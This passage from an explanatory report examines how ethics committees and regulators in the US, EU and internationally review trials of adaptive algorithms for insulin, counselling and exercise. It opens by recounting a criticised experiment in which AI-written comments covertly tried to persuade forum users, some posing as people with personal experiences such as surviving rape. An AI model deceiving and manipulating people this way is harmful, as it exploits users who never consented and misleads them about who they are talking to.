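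The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it was over, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. The researchers defended it by saying that people had to be unaware of the test for it to be realistic, that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on AI comments, and that a member of the team had checked every comment for harm. They also cited approval from their university's ethics committee.

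According to the university, the committee's approval came with advice to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but this advice wasn't binding. The moderators reported that the team later switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without going back to the committee. If so, the committee never reviewed the form of persuasion that raised the most serious privacy concerns.

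The moderators filed a complaint and asked the university to block publication. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first said that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and announced legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university said it would review such studies more strictly.

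Nobody measured whether the comments hurt anyone, so there is little evidence for the claim of minimal risk. Checking each comment's wording couldn't show how a rape survivor would feel on learning that the person who had shared a similar experience was a program. Users couldn't refuse to take part, because they didn't know they were being studied. The need for realism was also a weak excuse. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without posting there.

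## Which rules apply, and where do they fall short?

Somebody has to judge how dangerous a trial is before it begins, because that judgement determines who reviews it and how closely. Most of the rules assume that a treatment stays the same unless people decide to change it, so they are a poor fit for an algorithm that keeps learning during the trial.

### Minimal risk

US federal rules class a study as minimal risk if the harm or discomfort it is expected to cause is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations. One member of the ethics committee can approve some minimal-risk studies alone. For riskier studies, the consent process must explain what treatment or compensation is available for injuries, and the rules strictly limit research with children and prisoners.

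Committees have to weigh how likely a harm is against how bad it would be. In *Research Risks*, a policy updated in June 2026, the University of Nevada, Reno asks reviewers to compare a 1-in-10,000 risk of blindness with the same risk of severe stomach pain. It also contrasts a 1-in-10,000 chance of minor anxiety with a 1-in-5 chance.

A committee's assessment of an adaptive algorithm depends on whether it counts the risk per choice or per participant. If each choice has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of causing an injury, a participant in a trial like Oralytics, with 140 decision points, has a 1.4% chance of being injured. An insulin controller that doses every five minutes makes 24,192 choices in 12 weeks, which raises that chance to 91%. Investigators should therefore give the committee the risk per participant for the whole trial.

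Committees count only the risks that the research adds. *Risk/Benefit Analysis* (2002, last revised 2020), a policy of the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences Institutional Review Board, excludes the risks of treatment that participants would receive anyway. But it warns that treatment and research can be hard to separate, and that design features such as random assignment can create risks. By that reasoning, the risks of an algorithm's exploration count as research risks.

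People with type 1 diabetes need insulin whether or not they join a trial, so the research risks include the danger that the algorithm chooses a worse dose than they would otherwise have taken, but not the danger of taking insulin at all. In a counselling trial, if the algorithm's calls come on top of usual care, a participant who gets few of them is no worse off than outside the trial. If the calls replace counselling that the participant would otherwise have had, the research is responsible for the shortfall.

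### Significant-risk devices

The FDA applies a separate test when a trial studies the safety or effectiveness of a medical device, which can be software. A device poses significant risk if it could seriously endanger a participant's health, safety or welfare and is an implant, supports life, or is substantially important in treating disease. Any other device with the potential for serious risk also counts.

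A trial of a significant-risk device needs approval from both the FDA and an ethics committee. For other devices, the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) treats the sponsor as already having an approved application unless the FDA says otherwise, so the agency may never see the algorithm. The sponsor makes the first judgement about risk and the ethics committee reviews it, with help from the FDA's *Significant Risk and Nonsignificant Risk Medical Device Studies* (2006). The FDA can overrule a wrong judgement, but only if it learns of the trial.

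Even on the lighter route, the sponsor needs a monitoring plan, an explanation of why the risk is not significant, and a description of the device that includes "anticipated changes", according to the University of Pennsylvania IRB's *Abbreviated IDE Requirements US* (2023). A team whose algorithm keeps learning during the study should cover the algorithm's updates in that description.

The two tests give these results for three familiar interventions:

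| Intervention | Minimal risk? | Significant-risk device? |
|---|---|---|
| Toothbrushing reminder | Yes | No, and it may not be a medical device at all |
| Counselling for opioid misuse | Debatable, because too little support can come before an overdose, and leaked data could expose illegal drug use | Debatable, if the software counts as a device |
| Insulin | No | Yes |

The middle row is the difficult one because a reviewer who looks only at the content of a phone call will see no danger in it, and may give the trial the same light review as a toothbrushing app.

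In a significant-risk trial, the sponsor generally needs FDA approval before making an important change to the device or the plan. If a change responds to what the trial has shown and leaves the basic design alone, the sponsor can instead report it within five working days. Engineers make such changes one at a time, and it is less clear how the rules apply to an algorithm that revises its own policy every week. If the approved plan describes the learning procedure and its limits, each update is arguably part of the plan rather than a change to it. As with testing, that argument is stronger for a few bounded dose settings than for a large neural network.

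### Which choice should determine the risk?

Neither definition specifies whether a committee should judge an algorithm by its mildest option, its strongest, or the worst series of choices it could make.

| Intervention | Mildest option | Strongest option | Worst sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toothbrushing reminder | No prompt | One prompt | A prompt at all 140 decision points |
| Counselling for opioid misuse | A short recorded call | A 20-minute call with a counsellor | Twelve weeks of short recorded calls for someone close to an overdose |
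| Insulin | No extra dose | The largest permitted dose | Several large doses in a row, or a day without insulin |

Judging a trial's safety by its mildest option would make nearly every trial look safe, because the options usually include doing nothing. Using the strongest option works for a single drug dose but not for counselling, where the strongest option is the one that protects people.

Even the strongest option can look safe on its own but be dangerous when repeated. Suppose a hard limit caps each insulin dose at one unit, and one unit lowers a person's glucose by 45 mg/dL. At a glucose level of 180 mg/dL, a single dose is harmless, but three doses within half an hour would eventually lower it to 45 mg/dL, which is dangerously low.

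The committee should therefore start with the worst sequence, but it also needs to know how likely that sequence is. It can be more likely than it sounds. If an algorithm gives a patient the short recorded call with a probability of 0.8 each week, the chance of the patient getting it 12 weeks in a row is 0.8¹², or about 7%. In a trial with 228 patients, the size of the PowerED opioid study, about 16 would get only the short recorded call for all 12 weeks.

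This approach also gives designers a reason to set tighter hard limits, because the committee assesses what the limits would let the algorithm do and doesn't need to predict what it will learn. For example, a limit that accounts for active insulin rules out the three doses in a row, so the committee doesn't have to consider that sequence, provided that the limit still works when the sensor is wrong.

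### The Chilean exercise trial

A trial's classification can also depend on whether anyone calls it a clinical trial. *Automated Personalized Goal Setting for Individual Exercise Behavior* (Caro, Nguyen and Lipman, 2025) describes the plan for a study led from the University of Concepción in Chile. Its web app, Apptivate, offers workouts at three levels of difficulty. The plan was to recruit 500 university students for about 40 days in early 2026, after a one-week pilot planned for 800.

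The main study has three groups. In the first, students choose the difficulty level of their workouts. In the second, a learning algorithm recommends a level, but students can pick a different one. In the third, the algorithm sets the level. The algorithm learns from whether students complete their workouts.

Caro and colleagues state that their study does not count as a clinical trial under institutional guidelines, because an algorithm controls each round and the allocation is not fixed as it would be in a randomised controlled trial. The university's ethics committee reviewed the project and confirmed that it met national and international standards. The team still completed the SPIRIT checklist, the standard list of what a clinical trial protocol should contain.

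The reason for the exemption is weak. The plan assigns students to the three groups at random with equal probability, as an ordinary trial would, and the algorithm controls only the difficulty of the workouts. US federal rules define a clinical trial as research that prospectively assigns people to interventions to evaluate the effects on health-related outcomes. That definition applies whether a coin, a clinician or an algorithm makes the assignment.

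The physical risk is probably low, since exercise professionals checked the workouts and the study excludes people whose health limits exercise. But the algorithm would not distinguish a student who stops because of a sprained ankle from one who loses interest, since both leave the workout unfinished. The study's prize lottery also favours students who complete more workouts in a row, which gives someone with a sore knee a reason to carry on. Reviewers of clinical trials ordinarily consider issues like these.

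The larger problem is the precedent. If a study stops counting as a clinical trial when an algorithm chooses the intervention, then a trial in which an algorithm sets insulin doses would also be exempt. Other rules would almost certainly cover the insulin trial, but they might not cover a counselling trial.

### Wellness products

In the US, many trials that send participants messages fall outside device regulation. The FDA's *General Wellness* (January 6, 2026) covers low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle. The agency doesn't intend to check whether these products comply with its device rules, and some of their software is not legally a device.

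The test depends mainly on what the maker claims. An app may promote exercise or help people manage stress. It may also encourage habits that "may help living well with" a condition such as type 2 diabetes, if the benefit is generally accepted. It may not claim to treat an anxiety disorder. The product must also be low risk, which rules out anything that pierces the skin, is implanted or uses a technology that needs specific safety controls.

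A toothbrushing reminder or the exercise prompts in PEARL could qualify, but an insulin algorithm could not, because the guidance excludes products whose outputs people use to decide on medication doses. Brain stimulation does not qualify either, because although the FDA accepts claims about better concentration, it lists a neurostimulation product for improving memory as an example that is not low risk.

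The FDA's policy does not address how software chooses its messages or whether it learns online. An app that prompts people with diabetes to walk might qualify, even though a walk can cause low blood sugar in someone who takes insulin. The FDA notes that inclusion under the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

A university trial of a wellness app usually needs ethics review. But the federal research rules apply mainly to studies that the government funds or the FDA regulates. A company testing its own wellness app with its own money may fall outside these rules, so federal law may not require an ethics committee to review the algorithm.

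### Changes approved in advance

The FDA can approve software changes to marketed medical devices in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (updated August 2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application.

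The changes have to be limited and specific. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that the plan should state whether updates are automatic or manual, whether they apply to every device or only some, and how often they may occur. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use.

In the webinar FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows retraining to make detection faster if accuracy stays above a set level. A version that works 20% faster and is just as accurate needs no further review. Changing the dose of the drug used with the scanner would need a new application, because the plan doesn't mention dose changes. Officials said automatic updates add complexity and suggested limiting how far they can go.

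An insulin algorithm that keeps learning could fit this model if its plan specified either tests for each update or boundaries checked in advance. A plan to "improve glucose control" that set no limits on how would be too vague.

The plans are optional and accompany an application to sell a device. They don't authorise changes to an experimental device during a trial, but trial teams could borrow the format by giving the ethics committee a list of permitted updates, the test each update must pass and the conditions for returning to the previous version.

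### The European Union

The EU's medical device law and its AI Act overlap. The AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. Device law puts closed-loop treatment systems in its highest risk class, so this rule covers an automated insulin controller but not a toothbrushing reminder with no medical purpose.

The AI Act deals with learning more directly than the US rules do. Makers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later decisions, as in the loop described earlier, where an algorithm learns to withhold help from a group. Changes that the maker specified in advance and the original assessment covered don't require a new assessment. This approach closely resembles the FDA's change plans.

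These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed them until August 2, 2028, a year later than originally planned. Systems already on the market by then need not meet them until their design changes significantly. If an algorithm learns, somebody will have to decide whether an update counts as such a change.

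Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* concludes that AI-enabled devices are subject to both the AI Act and device law. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that the industry body wanted the AI requirements handled through device law alone. Its request was not granted, although industrial AI received an exemption. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate European Commission proposal from December 2025 to handle AI-enabled devices mainly under device law.

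The July regulation lets the Commission limit AI Act duties where device law already gives equal or better matching protection. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify which duties it will limit. Until it does, a team planning a long trial can't know exactly which requirements its product will have to meet when the trial ends.

The European Union extended the AI Act's scheme for testing high-risk AI in real-world conditions to medical devices, alongside the existing device rules. The scheme's original 2024 text required that people be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. That condition suits a program that screens job applications, but an insulin dose can't be reversed once the pump has delivered it.

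Device law already governs clinical investigations, but it is poorly suited to algorithms that update often. A sponsor that wants to make a change that would substantially affect participants' safety or the reliability of the data must notify the authorities and normally wait 38 days. An algorithm that updates weekly would change five times during that wait. As in the US, the practical solution is to include the learning procedure and its limits in the original plan.

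### International guidance

The International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry, publishes the main international standard for good clinical practice. Under the current version, E6(R3), from January 2025, sponsors should match their safeguards to the risks and validate the computer systems a trial relies on, including later changes to those systems. A sponsor would therefore need to validate each update to an adaptive algorithm before it affects participants, or validate the full range of permitted updates in advance.

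The International Council for Harmonisation released E20, a draft guideline on adaptive trials, for comment in June 2025. It defines an adaptive design as one with changes planned in advance and based on accumulating data. Dropping an ineffective dose at a scheduled analysis fits this definition, but a learning algorithm fits it only partly, because the team plans the rule for updating the algorithm's policy for choosing interventions but doesn't know which policies will result.

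Both documents concern trials of medicines, and E20 mainly covers the large trials that support approval. Neither was designed for a counselling app. Device trials have their own good-practice standard, ISO 14155, but many behavioural trials do not have to follow any equivalent.

Shanmugam, Rajendran and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 37 papers and 19 official documents from several countries. They found that regulators' expectations are still fragmented, especially for systems that keep learning. The conclusion is believable, but the review is not a reliable guide to current law. It describes the FDA's Software Precertification Program as part of the current system, although the agency ended that pilot in 2022.

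### SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI

Two reporting standards from 2020 add items on AI to existing checklists, SPIRIT-AI for trial protocols and CONSORT-AI for published trial results. Researchers should state which version of the algorithm they used, how they handled poor or missing input data, and how the algorithm's output affected decisions. They should also report any analysis of the algorithm's errors, or explain why they didn't do one. The Chilean team used the general SPIRIT checklist, which lacks these items.

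The request for a version number makes sense for a fixed program, but Oralytics used one learning procedure and dozens of weekly policies, so a single version number would not identify the policy that chose a particular prompt. CONSORT-AI discussed continuously learning systems in 2020 but left them out because health care had few concrete examples at the time. Trials such as Oralytics have since provided such examples.

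"Error" is also hard to define for an algorithm that explores. MiWaves made a clear error when it gave one participant the option chosen for another. But an algorithm can also harm a participant while working as designed, by trying an option that looks worse. A report that lists only malfunctions would leave out that harm.

Compliance with the CONSORT-AI reporting standard has been mixed. Plana and colleagues (2022) examined 41 randomised trials of machine learning in health care and found that none met every item. In 38 trials, the researchers did not report an analysis of performance errors, and in the same number they did not explain how they handled poor or missing data. Some of the trials predated the standard, so judging them by it is a little unfair.

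Martindale and colleagues (2024) found better reporting in a later set of 65 trials, which met a median of 90% of the CONSORT-AI items. Only ten of the trials mentioned using CONSORT-AI, and just three of the 52 journals that published them explicitly endorsed or required it. The algorithm's version was among the items most often missing, so a trial can meet 90% of the items without telling readers which version its participants received.

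A useful report on an algorithm that learns online would identify the learning code, date every update, and link each choice to the policy in use at the time. It would also include the records of probabilities and delivered interventions described earlier.
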